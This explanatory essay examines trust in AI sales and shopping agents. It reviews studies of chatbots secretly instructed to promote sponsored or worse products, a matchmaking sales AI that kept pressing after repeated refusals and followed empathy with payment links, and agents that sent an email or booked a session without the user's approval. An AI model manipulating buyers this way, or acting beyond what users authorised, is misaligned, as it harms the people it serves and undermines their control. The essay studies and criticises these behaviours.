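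After the debriefing told participants which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups. The fall under search placement was 1.2 points and not statistically significant. The drop in the persuasion groups is larger when measured only among people who had first kept a book. Each group had about 150 of them, and between 23 and 26, or about one in six, switched to the dollar, compared with 10 of 133 in the search group.

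Most people therefore stood by their choice, but a noticeable minority changed their minds. The minority may have decided that the book was a poor match, or they may have disliked being manipulated. The people who saw labels had known about the sponsorship all along, yet they changed their minds as often as the others, which suggests that they learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

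Two other studies did measure trust. In *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025), 265 people each received €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep what they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. According to Zac and Gal's summary, people who used the chatbots spent more than those who used search, although they reported lower trust and found the task harder. High trust therefore can't explain the extra spending.

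Tang and colleagues found, by contrast, that participants rated the chatbot more credible and helpful when its answers contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none. The advertising instructions made the answers slightly worse on some tests. Accuracy on one test of general knowledge fell from 64.6% to 62.2%, and an AI judge scored the chatbot's conversation lower in every category. On Lee and See's graph, people's trust rose while the system's capability fell slightly.

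That result comes closest to demonstrating over-trust in these shopping and advertising studies, but the evidence is limited. Each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 participants, and the researchers tested quality on a smaller model than the ones participants used. The result doesn't contradict Zac and Gal's, because they compared chatbots with search, while Tang and colleagues compared a chatbot that advertised with one that didn't.

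### When the promoted product is worse

To show that promotion harms buyers, researchers need a promoted product that is measurably worse for the buyer and a comparison group that chooses without the promotion. The experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) had both. Participants divided an income between savings and a fund that tracked an invented share index. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index and differed only in fees.

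Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units and 3%. If an investor pays in 100 units a period, A leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 units of each payment, before any growth, and B leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.18. Both funds grow at the same rate, so B finishes about 2% ahead whatever the market does. For an investor who pays in 45 units, A is better, leaving 39.13 units to B's 37.83. B becomes the better choice above about 67 units. Each investor therefore had one right choice, regardless of their attitude to risk, but most would have needed some arithmetic to find it.

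Some investors chose a provider alone, while others consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which was given the fees and the amount invested. When the researchers tested the chatbot with a neutral question, it identified the better provider 99% of the time. In the experiment, they randomly chose which provider it had to promote.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
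|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented as neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. That share fell by 29 points when the neutral-seeming chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was also more persuasive than the human advisers, whichever fund it promoted. In a smaller follow-up with people who worked as financial advisers, the difference was smaller, but the chatbot was still more persuasive.

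This experiment also shows roughly how much investors should have relied on the chatbot. The chatbot promoted a fund chosen at random, so its recommendation was correct about half the time, while investors working alone chose correctly 64% of the time. Yet investors who used it chose the fund it promoted about three times in four. Someone who knew how the experiment worked would have ignored the recommendation and used the chatbot only to explain the fees.

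Investors resisted bad advice a little better than good advice. The neutral-seeming chatbot persuaded about 65% of those who would otherwise have chosen differently when its advice was good, and 46% when it was bad. These estimates assume that it put nobody off the fund it promoted. Investors' reliance therefore had some resolution, but too little to protect many of them.

Greubel and colleagues' result is strong evidence of misuse, but their closing questionnaire covered satisfaction with the advice, its perceived influence and confidence in the choice, rather than trust in the chatbot. The stakes were also tiny. For an investor who paid in 100 units a period, the wrong fund cost about 22 units (roughly 6 pence) at average growth. The same 2% would matter far more in a pension, though people might also take more care with one.

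Ordinary products rarely have a single right answer, so studies of harm to shoppers must use rougher measures. In the Amazon experiment, people with the steering version of ChatGPT spent over €1 more on average than those who used search, and the clothes they bought had no better customer ratings. This seems like a small loss, though ratings are a crude measure of quality, and a buyer may have liked the more expensive shirt more. Spending also rose with ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini, which had no instructions to sell. Zac and Gal attribute part of the increase to the chatbots' tendency to favor established brands, so a buyer can overspend even when the assistant isn't working for a seller.

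A better test would choose sponsored products through bidding, as real markets do, rather than at random. The highest bidder may be the firm with the largest profit margin, or the one whose product suits the customer best. Greubel and colleagues cite tests in which commercial incentives led models to favour more expensive sponsored products. The experiment could also include a control group, measure trust just before the purchase, and follow up on prices, returns and satisfaction after some months of use.

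### Labels and warnings

The usual remedy for hidden advertising is to label it. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiments, 55.5% of participants who saw labels and a warning chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who did not see them. The difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the labels may have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to confirm. The two groups also came from experiments about three weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment. The much clearer result is that over half of the labelled group still chose a sponsored book, about twice the share under chat placement.

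The label did nothing to the sales pitch. The assistant praised sponsored books and played down the others almost exactly as before, and occasionally presented the sponsorship itself as a recommendation. (A label that worked well wouldn't necessarily make everyone avoid sponsored books, since some of them were good matches. It would help people discount the pitch.)

A label can also fail because people don't notice it. Tang and colleagues put a "Sponsored" link in the corner of their chatbot's answers. About half of the participants who were shown the link did not notice it, and only three or four clicked on it. More of them questioned the chatbot about the advertisements or asked it to stop. The disclosure still made people trust the chatbot less and find it more intrusive.

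Greubel and colleagues tried a different disclosure. They told investors who used the bank's chatbot that another participant, in the role of the bank, would get a bonus that depended on the investors' choice. As the table shows, this made almost no difference. Investors knew that the advice might be slanted, but the disclosure didn't say which fund earned the bonus, so they could not easily allow for it.

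Lowering people's trust in an AI doesn't necessarily reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people on AI that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. Explicit warnings about this behavior slightly lowered people's trust in the system's performance and morals but did not reduce the AI's influence on them. A plain notice that the system was an AI changed neither kind of trust.

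The most encouraging result comes from an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group that saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and its orders to hide its goal. Their views moved by only 6.3 points.

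The AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to give users this information since 2 August 2026. On this evidence, the rule will do little to protect people from persuasion unless they also learn what the chatbot is meant to achieve.

It is less clear why revealing the chatbot's purpose worked in politics while "Sponsored" labels did so little in the bookshop. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions for persuading them, whereas the label only marked the product. Participants who saw the instructions silently argued back more, which is easier on a political question than on the merits of an unfamiliar novel. The political study also measured a shift in opinion, while the bookshop study measured a choice of book. Showing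 shoppers an assistant's actual sales instructions would help separate these explanations.

Sellers have little reason to volunteer such a disclosure. Participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may fade as people get used to the notices, and that a company could misreport its chatbot's purpose. They therefore want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

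## Sales agents observed with real customers

The readers in Salvi and colleagues' study were choosing a free eBook, and the investors in Greubel and colleagues' study could lose only pennies. Companies that use sales agents with paying customers can observe decisions that cost people real money. But these companies mostly record what customers bought, and seldom how much they trusted the agent or whether that trust was warranted.

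### Sales calls from a machine

The best-known field experiment predates today's chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in Asia to get a loan-renewal sales call from an inexperienced worker, a proficient worker or a chatbot. All the calls were tightly structured. The chatbot never told some customers that it was a machine, and it told others at one of three points, the earliest being before the conversation began.

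The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. Telling customers beforehand that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of the inexperienced workers. Customers who knew were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), Luo traces this wariness to films like *The Terminator*, but that is a guess the experiment did not test.

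Some of the fall was probably due to under-trust. The chatbot was equally competent in both conditions, but one piece of information made customers think much less of its abilities. Lee and See's feedback loop also applies, because a customer who cuts the call short never hears how well the chatbot would have answered. Customers who had used AI before reacted less strongly.

A system's trustworthiness depends on whether it serves the customer's goals, but the experiment counted loans sold and didn't measure whether customers needed or could afford them. Someone who turned down an unnecessary loan because the caller was a robot made a good decision for a poor reason. Customers in the comparison group could easily have thought they were talking to a person and may have trusted the caller too much, so that group is a doubtful standard too. The 79.7% therefore measures how much reliance fell,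 and nobody knows how much of that fall was a mistake.

Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later softened the effect. Later disclosure helps the seller but is a poor way to calibrate trust, because customers learn what they are dealing with only after they have listened to the pitch as if it came from a person.

Disclosure had a much smaller effect in a later experiment. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a voice chatbot call 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, to offer them loads. When the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start, the chance of a response fell by about 11%. Responding to a call about work is a much smaller step than taking out a loan, so we can't conclude from the smaller drop that people had got used to machines in the meantime.

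Xu and colleagues also tested interjections and filler words such as "um" in the same experiment. These raised the chance of a response by over 5.6% and the chance that a driver intended to accept an order by over 10.1%. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* reports that the fillers worked about equally well when drivers knew the caller was a machine. Xu and colleagues think the fillers increased trust, because drivers also told the human-sounding chatbot more. If so, this is a clear case of trust moving straight up on Lee and See's graph, since filler words don't improve the freight offer.

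AI callers do worse when the request is unwelcome. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI was substantially less effective than human callers at collecting late payments from borrowers. Handing the calls to humans after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that promises made to an AI may feel less binding. That explanation has little to do with trust, because a borrower could believe everything the AI told them and still not mind breaking a promise to it.

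### Matchmaking for parents

These experiments show little of what the agent did during the conversation. Chen and colleagues studied a large Chinese matchmaking platform in much more detail. Parents sign up on the platform for their adult children. Consultants chat with the parents over WeChat Work, a business messaging service, and try to sell them a premium plan for ¥469 a month or ¥1,688 a year. In 2025 the platform added an AI consultant built on a large language model.

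Chen and colleagues followed each conversation on two tracks. The sales track has six stages: building rapport, drawing out needs, activating "pain points" (making the parent feel the problem), introducing the product, handling objections and closing. A rule-based program assigned every message to a stage. The researchers checked five conversations by hand and found that the program had identified the furthest stage correctly about 80% of the time.

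The other track is a trust ladder, which infers the parent's trust from behaviour. The table lists its levels, and the last column shows the Trust Gate, a rule Chen and colleagues later proposed for how far the agent may go at each level.

| Trust level | What the parent does | Sales stages the Trust Gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| T0: no trust | Ignores or rejects contact | Rapport only |
| T1: the platform is credible | Replies and starts to chat | Rapport and needs |
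| T2: the agent is helpful | Volunteers personal information | Up to introducing the product |
| T3: there is evidence of success | Believes the platform can deliver | Up to handling objections |
| T4: my child can find a match | Discusses specific requirements | All six, including closing |
| T5: the price is reasonable | Discusses buying | All six |

A further label, T6, marks a collapse of trust after the purchase.

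### Which conversations ended in a sale

Chen and colleagues were mainly testing whether sales conversations that scored high on a scorecard led to sales. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, rated the conversations from 1 to 5 on need elicitation, empathy, pacing, objection handling, memory of the conversation, product accuracy and consistency with the brand.

In a pilot with 14 conversations, those without a sale scored higher on average (2.70) than those with one (2.48). But the AI was the seller in ten of the conversations and sold nothing, while humans made all three sales. The AI scored higher than the humans on memory (3.7 against 2.6) and lower on pacing (1.6 against 2.4), so comparing conversations with and without a sale mostly meant comparing human sellers with the AI.

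The pilot has another problem that the paper doesn't discuss. The researchers had no payment records at that point, so they counted a sale whenever a parent reached T5. But all their human conversations came from completed transactions, and they rated one of these at only T3. This real sale, the highest-scoring human conversation, apparently went into the no-sale group. Moving it to the sale group would reverse the result, to 2.73 with a sale and 2.62 without.

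The second phase was better. It used 60 conversations, all with human consultants, and records of who had paid. Only 319 of the 59,316 conversations in the pool (about 0.5%) had ended in a sale, so the researchers sampled 25 that had ended in payment and 35 that had not.

The researchers measured each quality's association with payment using Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no association. Need elicitation (ρ = 0.368) and pacing (ρ = 0.354) were both associated with payment, even after a correction for testing seven qualities, but memory was not (ρ = 0.018). Pacing was still associated with payment when they controlled for conversation length. Each extra point on the pacing scale was associated with about three times the odds of payment, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.4 to 7.2.

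In Lee and See's terms, Chen and colleagues take need elicitation and pacing as evidence of a trustworthy purpose, that is, that the agent acts in the parent's interest. (Elsewhere they treat pacing as a kind of performance.) But good questions are weak evidence of purpose, since a consultant may ask about a parent's worries either to help or to find out which pitch will work. The book-selling chatbots also tied their sponsored titles to what readers had told them.

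Causation could also run the other way. The AI judge read the whole conversation, including the parent's replies. A parent who already wants to buy answers questions readily and raises few objections, and almost any consultant would look well paced with a customer like that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that the 60 conversations can't show whether the same qualities matter when the seller is an AI.

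### How the AI sold

Chen and colleagues compared 100 of the AI's conversations with 30 successful human ones. Both usually reached the closing stage, the AI in 72% of its conversations and the humans in 97% of theirs, but the AI kept trying to close for much longer. Its conversations averaged 25.1 messages at that stage, against 4.5 for the humans. They also switched between sales stages about 90 times on average, against 26, which suggests that the AI kept returning to earlier stages.

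The researchers read ten of the AI's conversations closely. In six, the parent rejected the pitch at least three times and the AI kept selling. In seven, the AI expressed empathy and immediately followed with a purchase link.

The AI's individual replies were mostly fine. Chen and colleagues cut successful human conversations off at 50 points and compared the AI's next message with the one the consultant had written. The AI won 19 comparisons, lost 19 and tied 12, and it scored higher than the humans on empathy. Its main fault was when and how often it pressed for a sale, which testing one reply at a time could not have shown.

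### The Trust Gate

The Trust Gate is meant to stop the agent from closing before the parent shows signs of trust. Chen and colleagues say that the parent was still at T1 in half of the AI conversations that reached closing. It isn't clear which conversations they mean, because their published ratings cover only ten AI conversations and place three of them at T1.

They added rules alongside the Gate that required the agent to classify refusals as soft, hard or terminal, stay within a message limit at each stage, and leave three messages between empathy and selling. They also changed the scorecard so that an agent that continues after three refusals gets the lowest mark for pacing and no more than 2.4 overall. They write that persisting after a clear rejection is harassment.

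The researchers then ran two test cycles, each comparing two versions of the agent's instructions. Any failure on a critical safety case ruled a version out, whatever its other scores. Both versions failed in the first cycle, mostly on recognising refusals. After the new rules were added, one version passed every critical case and was approved for deployment. The other had better pacing (2.84 against 2.70) but was rejected because it missed a soft refusal.

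This is a sensible way to run a safety check, but it is very weak evidence for the Gate. The percentages imply only 18 critical cases. Several rules changed at once, and the approved version's pacing score rose only from 2.56 to 2.70 between cycles. Nobody has compared customers who dealt with a gated agent with customers who dealt with an ungated one, so there is no evidence about the Gate's effect on sales, refunds or trust.

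The Gate checks whether the parent trusts the agent enough for the next step, but not whether the agent deserves that trust, so a parent who trusts a bad agent would pass. Some of the signs of trust are also easy to produce. Closing becomes available at T4, when the parent discusses specific requirements for a match. Most parents would presumably do that with any matchmaker who asked, so an agent rewarded for sales could learn to ask early.

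The rule about refusals looks more robust, because it doesn't depend on estimating anybody's trust. (The Gate also only governs the conversation, and doesn't replace a confirmation before payment.)

### Whether the parents misjudged the AI

Chen and colleagues describe the AI's results as trust miscalibration in Lee and See's sense, because the AI reached closing in 72% of conversations while no parent reached T5, the level of trust the researchers associate with buying.

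These two figures come from different samples. The 72% is from 100 conversations, and the zero is from the ten that the researchers picked for high engagement and scored. Even in a random sample, finding none in ten would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. By the platform's records, ten human conversations picked at random would contain no sale about 95% of the time.

The comparison with human consultants makes the AI look even worse, because the researchers chose the 30 human conversations for their success. We don't know how many messages human consultants send at the closing stage when the customer isn't interested, and they may well pester people too.

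The trust ratings are uncertain because a language model, Claude, assigned them and no human checked them. Claude was also rating conversations that Claude had generated. The ratings also don't show a complete absence of trust. Three of the ten AI conversations reached T3, where the parent believes the platform can deliver, and one reached T4, where the Trust Gate would have let the agent close.

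A deeper problem with T5 is that its defining sign is talk of buying, so saying that no parent reached the trust threshold comes close to saying that no parent seriously discussed a purchase. A parent could trust the consultant completely and still decide that ¥1,688 is too much, or that their son would be furious. Conversely, in 23% of the successful human conversations, the parent skipped levels of the ladder and decided quickly because of a need they already had.

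Even if the ratings are right and the parents didn't trust the AI, their distrust was miscalibrated only if the AI deserved more trust than it got. It had ignored repeated refusals and used sympathy to lead into a payment link. A parent who concluded that it wasn't on their side had good evidence, and may have been fairly well calibrated.

The agent's behaviour didn't match the parents' trust. It pressed for a step that required more trust than they had, which makes this a case of premature action. The diagnosis affects what the platform should fix. If the parents had misjudged a good agent, the platform could show them its record, but if they were right that the agent was pushy, the platform should fix the agent and not try to change their trust.

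We can't fully settle this from the data, because nobody measured how good the matchmaking was. If the platform was good at finding spouses, some parents may have been right to distrust the agent but wrong to reject a service that would have helped their child. Judging the two separately requires functional specificity, which is hard to achieve when the pushy agent is also the main source of information about the service.

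### Buyers who wanted refunds

Half of the successful human conversations showed trust problems after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund, which may be signs of the opposite error. If these figures refer to the 30 conversations the researchers annotated, they amount to about 15 and 13 buyers.

The consultants' sales methods may explain some of this. Chen and colleagues report that all the human agents used scarcity to create urgency once the conversation reached the price. Some customers were elderly parents with little experience of digital services, who bought on impulse late at night. In the most common pattern among these sales (37%), the parent hesitated repeatedly around T4 and T5 and needed reassurance.

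Some of these buyers probably trusted the consultant too much, but a refund request can have other causes. The service may have got worse after they paid, the adult child may have objected, or the parent may have given in to pressure without ever trusting the consultant much. The ladder can't separate these cases, because any parent who discusses buying counts as T5, whatever the reason.

This makes the human conversations a strange model for the AI to copy. Chen and colleagues use them as examples of sales and trust increasing together, but an AI that learned to match them would also learn to sell in a way that leaves about four in ten customers wanting their money back. The researchers warn that optimising for a first purchase may conflict with users' long-term welfare. Their payment data don't include refunds, so the study can't rule out that the qualities associated with a sale are also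 associated with regret.

### Conversion as a measure of trust

Companies have good reasons to track their conversion rate, the share of people who buy, but it counts good and bad purchases alike.

An agent's conversion rate doesn't show whether the service suits the customers who buy it. Suppose a matchmaking service would suit 200 out of 1,000 parents. If one agent sells it to 50 parents it suits, and another sells it to 10 parents it suits and 40 who buy it by mistake, both agents convert 5%. When only 0.5% of conversations end in a sale, as on the Chinese platform, the conversion rate also gives almost no information about the other 99.5% of customers, who may have distrusted the agent, trusted it but not needed the service, or just stopped replying.

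In the field experiments, conversion rates changed easily for reasons unrelated to what the customer was getting. Telling customers that the agent was an AI cut loan sales by four-fifths, although the loan was the same. Truck drivers were more willing to accept the same freight when the agent used filler words. If conversion rates reflected how well people judged an offer, neither change should have had much effect.

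Following customers after they buy is more useful, as Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did on a large cross-border shopping platform in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*. In September and October 2023, 44,614 shoppers asked for help before buying. The platform gave some of them an AI chatbot and sent the rest an automatic message saying no help was available. The chatbot raised the share who bought by 21.7%, from about 6% to just over 7%. In further tests, it did about as well as human agents.

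Higher sales might reflect distorted choices, so Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and looked at ratings. The return rate did not clearly change, and the share of favourable ratings rose by 4.5%, though this result was only marginally significant. These findings are fairly reassuring, but the average order was only about $27, and people may not bother to return a disappointing purchase that small. The platform didn't share the chat transcripts, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the effect came from information and how much from persuasion. Across the platform's AI tools, inexperienced shoppers responded most, perhaps because they needed the most help or because they were the easiest to persuade.

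A much larger trial, Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (October 2026), tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. On the 20 sites that had staffed live chat, 11.26% of the people who chatted with Javo bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a human. Javo disclosed that it was an AI in its greeting, so disclosure doesn't always ruin an agent's results. But these shoppers had chosen to open a chat, while Luo and colleagues' customers received a phone call. The trial also didn't test Javo without the disclosure, so it can't show how disclosure affected these results.

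The extra sales didn't seem to lead to more regret. Shoppers returned 4.0% of orders on sites with Javo and 4.1% without any agent, and cancellations and complaints were also slightly lower with Javo. These results need caution, because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports no independent statistical review. The paper also gives the margin for counting Javo as no worse than humans as 10% in its plan and 7% in its results, without listing the change among its deviations. (Javo passes either way.)

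Tannenbaum had human auditors read a sample of the conversations, which comes closer to measuring trustworthiness than any sales figure does. They found false scarcity, false urgency or invented popularity in only 0.01% of Javo's messages. The auditors also checked for pushing again after a clear no, which Chen and colleagues found in six of their ten AI conversations, but Tannenbaum's paper gives no separate figure for it.

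## What people let agents do, and what happens when agents do more

The agents in these field trials talked to customers, who still decided whether to pay. By late 2026, consumers could also use agents that make purchases themselves. In September, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which compete with Meta's agent, Muse. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) adds that dots can send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects.

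In December OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge also reports that dots ask before taking sensitive actions, though users may disagree with OpenAI about which actions are sensitive.

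The Plus plan has no ads, so a dot on it has less reason to sell than a shop's assistant does. It can still act prematurely by doing something the user hasn't agreed to.

### Which steps people would hand over

*Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026) reports March 2026 results from a poll in which Ipsos asked 7,954 people in 15 markets which shopping tasks they had used AI for or would consider using it for. All of them had heard of AI tools.

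| Task | Have used AI for it | Would consider it | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research products before buying | 27% | 43% | 22% |
| Compare prices across retailers | 21% | 47% | 23% |
| Create shopping lists | 14% | 37% | 38% |
| Watch prices and buy when they drop | 12% | 42% | 35% |
| Buy items automatically | 9% | 24% | 52% |

Risk alone doesn't explain the refusals. More people refused help with a shopping list, where a mistake does almost no harm, than refused to let AI buy something when its price dropped. Many of them probably refused because they don't need help with a list, not because they distrust AI.

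People were also much more open to letting an agent buy an item when its price drops (54% had done it or would consider it) than to automatic buying in general (33%). Neither requires the user's approval at the moment of purchase, but with a price drop the user has presumably chosen the item in advance.

PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa company commissioned, divides a purchase into smaller steps. Of 5,241 consumers surveyed in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, and 44% would let it start a purchase for them to approve. 35% would give it access to their saved payment details, and 6% would give it full autonomy. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* also reports that some people would let an agent fill a shopping cart but not pay.

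PYMNTS Intelligence calls this decline a "trust gradient", but the figures would fall even if each person's trust in the agent stayed the same from step to step, because the later steps require more trust. Some people may also trust the agent's choice and still want to make the final decision.

### From 6% to 69%

Surveys published in 2026 differ widely on how many people would let an agent buy without asking. The highest figure comes from the marketing agency Croud, which found that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something for them without approving the transaction (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). In a Visa survey, according to Chain Store Age's *Visa*, 27% of Americans were comfortable with AI spending money on its own without limits, while six in ten would not let it spend anything without approval.

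Much of the disagreement depends on whether the question is about some purchases or all of them.

| Survey | Run or paid for by | Would allow some purchases without approval | Would give the agent a free hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConsumerAffairs | Croud | 69% | – |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | Visa | 61% | 6% |
| Wilson, US poll | Ipsos | about 52% | 15% |
| Chain Store Age | Visa | about 40% | 27% |

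The 52% combines two groups from Ipsos's February poll of 1,500 American adults, the 15% who would give AI full autonomy to buy and the 37% (557 people) who would let it buy depending on the product or the cost. Most of the 557 set low limits, and only 8% of them would let it spend $250 or more. Wilson adds the two lowest brackets and concludes that 48% would allow purchases under $50. But the brackets appear to be maximum amounts, so people with higher limits would presumably allow a $50 purchase too.

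PYMNTS Intelligence apparently got its 61% figure by counting everyone who accepted at least one of eleven conditions. Only 22% chose the most popular condition, a 24-hour right to cancel. Like a return policy, a right to cancel means a purchase requires less trust.

Survey questions can also combine buying with choosing. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 322 Americans and found that at most 11% would let AI make purchase decisions, even for household supplies. This may be consistent with Croud's 69%, because a person can let an agent reorder their usual detergent without letting it decide which detergent to buy. When Ipsos asked Americans how AI should choose products, 29% wanted the brand they already buy most often and 24% would let AI pick the best option.

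Sponsors probably affect a survey's headlines more than its answers. Visa, which sponsored the PYMNTS Intelligence report, earns money from card payments, and the report highlights that 61% of consumers are ready to let agents buy "today", given the right safeguards. The 6% who would give an agent full autonomy come from the same survey.

None of these surveys can identify over-trust or under-trust, because they measured people's attitudes and not how well the agents buy. In the Ipsos data, 66% of people in China had used or would consider automatic purchasing, compared with 16% in Japan. Without a record of how often agents order the wrong thing in each country, we can't tell which population's trust is better calibrated.

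Wilson argues that trust determines adoption, noting that China has both more trust and more use of AI for product research than France. But the trust figures measure confidence that companies using AI will protect personal data. Someone could have that confidence and still expect an agent to choose a bad mattress. China and France also differ in many other ways that could affect adoption.

### The email that nobody had checked

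Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave people a real agent, whereas survey respondents mostly had to imagine one. They selected 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech from 64 who answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw, the open-source agent in the study, which can read and write files, browse the web and send messages.

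Each student spent 25 to 30 minutes with OpenClaw on a study computer that held made-up documents and a test email account. They used it for five tasks, always in the same order: finding a tuition deadline in a folder, writing and sending an email to a professor, comparing three internship offers, planning a two-day schedule, and identifying the right version of an assignment to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures, three of which appear below.

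| Task | Stakes, as the researchers set them | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. Of the five tasks, this one had the lowest trust and by far the strongest wish for the agent to ask first. That wish was statistically significantly stronger than for each of the other four tasks, and trust was significantly lower than for every other task except the schedule.

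All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email was adequate or good. One wrote that sending it unchecked was risky but that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it did more than they would have authorised. This differs from disappointment with a bad answer and from automation surprise, in which pilots, for example, can't work out what the cockpit automation has done or why. The students understood that the agent had sent the email.

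The study is better evidence that these students wanted to see an email before it went out than that they had regrets. Nobody asked them directly about regret. Their comments answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, so students who were fairly relaxed about the email could still have named the missing preview.

The email task also had the lowest success rating, 0.6 points below the next lowest, so some of the fall in trust could simply be disappointment with the email. Disappointment is a weaker explanation for the demand for approval, which rose much more than the success rating fell.

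It isn't obvious that OpenClaw broke any instruction either, because the task was to have it draft and send an email. One student admitted telling it to send the email once it was written, but thought a guardrail should still have stopped it. Instructions like this authorise an email before the user has seen the text, and the agent treated the student's permission to send an email as approval of the text too.

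### Trusting the work but not the timing

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students calibrated their trust to each task. In Lee and See's terms, the study is evidence of functional specificity, because trust in the same agent varied with the task. Showing calibration would require comparing that trust with the agent's reliability at each task, and the researchers collected only the students' own ratings of its success.

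Delegation regret adds a distinction to functional specificity. An agent's work can be divided by subject, and also into preparing an action and deciding when to take it. A student could be right to trust OpenClaw's writing but wrong to trust it to wait for approval, since good drafts are no evidence that the agent will show the next one before sending it.

People can only adjust their trust in a function they know about. In the schedule task, OpenClaw saved a file to the student's folder, and eight of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them. Before that, they had no reason to trust or distrust its file creation. The surprise doesn't seem to have lowered trust much, since trust in that task still averaged 3.85.

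Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and visibility to other people matter more than high stakes. Their design makes this hard to establish, because they also classed the submission check as irreversible, even though the agent only named a file for the student to submit. The study therefore compares the email task, in which the agent acted on the outside world, with four tasks in which it mostly supplied answers. The researchers accept that they can't tell which feature of the email task caused the reaction, and the fixed order of tasks adds to the uncertainty.

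This version of OpenClaw also lacked a preview, and an agent that showed its drafts might have got much higher ratings for the same email. The researchers think their results understate the problem, because the students knew no professor would receive the message and people less used to AI would be warier. That seems likely, but computer science students may also know more about what can go wrong.

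After the experience, 18 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot and 14 rated it more capable. This didn't lead to disuse, since none ruled out using it, but nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks.

### Losing trust when nothing went wrong

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied how trust changes over several encounters with an agent that takes the initiative. The 30 participants were students and working professionals, 26 of whom had used AI agents. They read 14 invented scenarios, including four logs that each covered a week.

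In one log, someone learning a language tells the agent to always ask before adding a review session to their calendar. On day 2 the agent proposes a session and the user agrees. On day 4 it adds a 15-minute session without asking, then reports that it did so. The slot is free and all the details are right. Participants imagined themselves as the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7.

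When an agent respected the user's stated preference and then went against it, trust fell by 1.86 points on average, nearly half the range of the scale. When it went back to respecting the preference, trust rose by 1.27 points. In logs where the agent complied, then either overstepped or wrongly held back, and then complied again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate (4.71).

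The ratings behind that last pattern can't include all 30 participants, because 30 whole-number ratings can't average 4.71. All three averages are possible with 7, 14, 21 or 28 ratings. The day 4 survey page also reminded participants of their earlier rating before asking for a new one, which may have encouraged them to change it.

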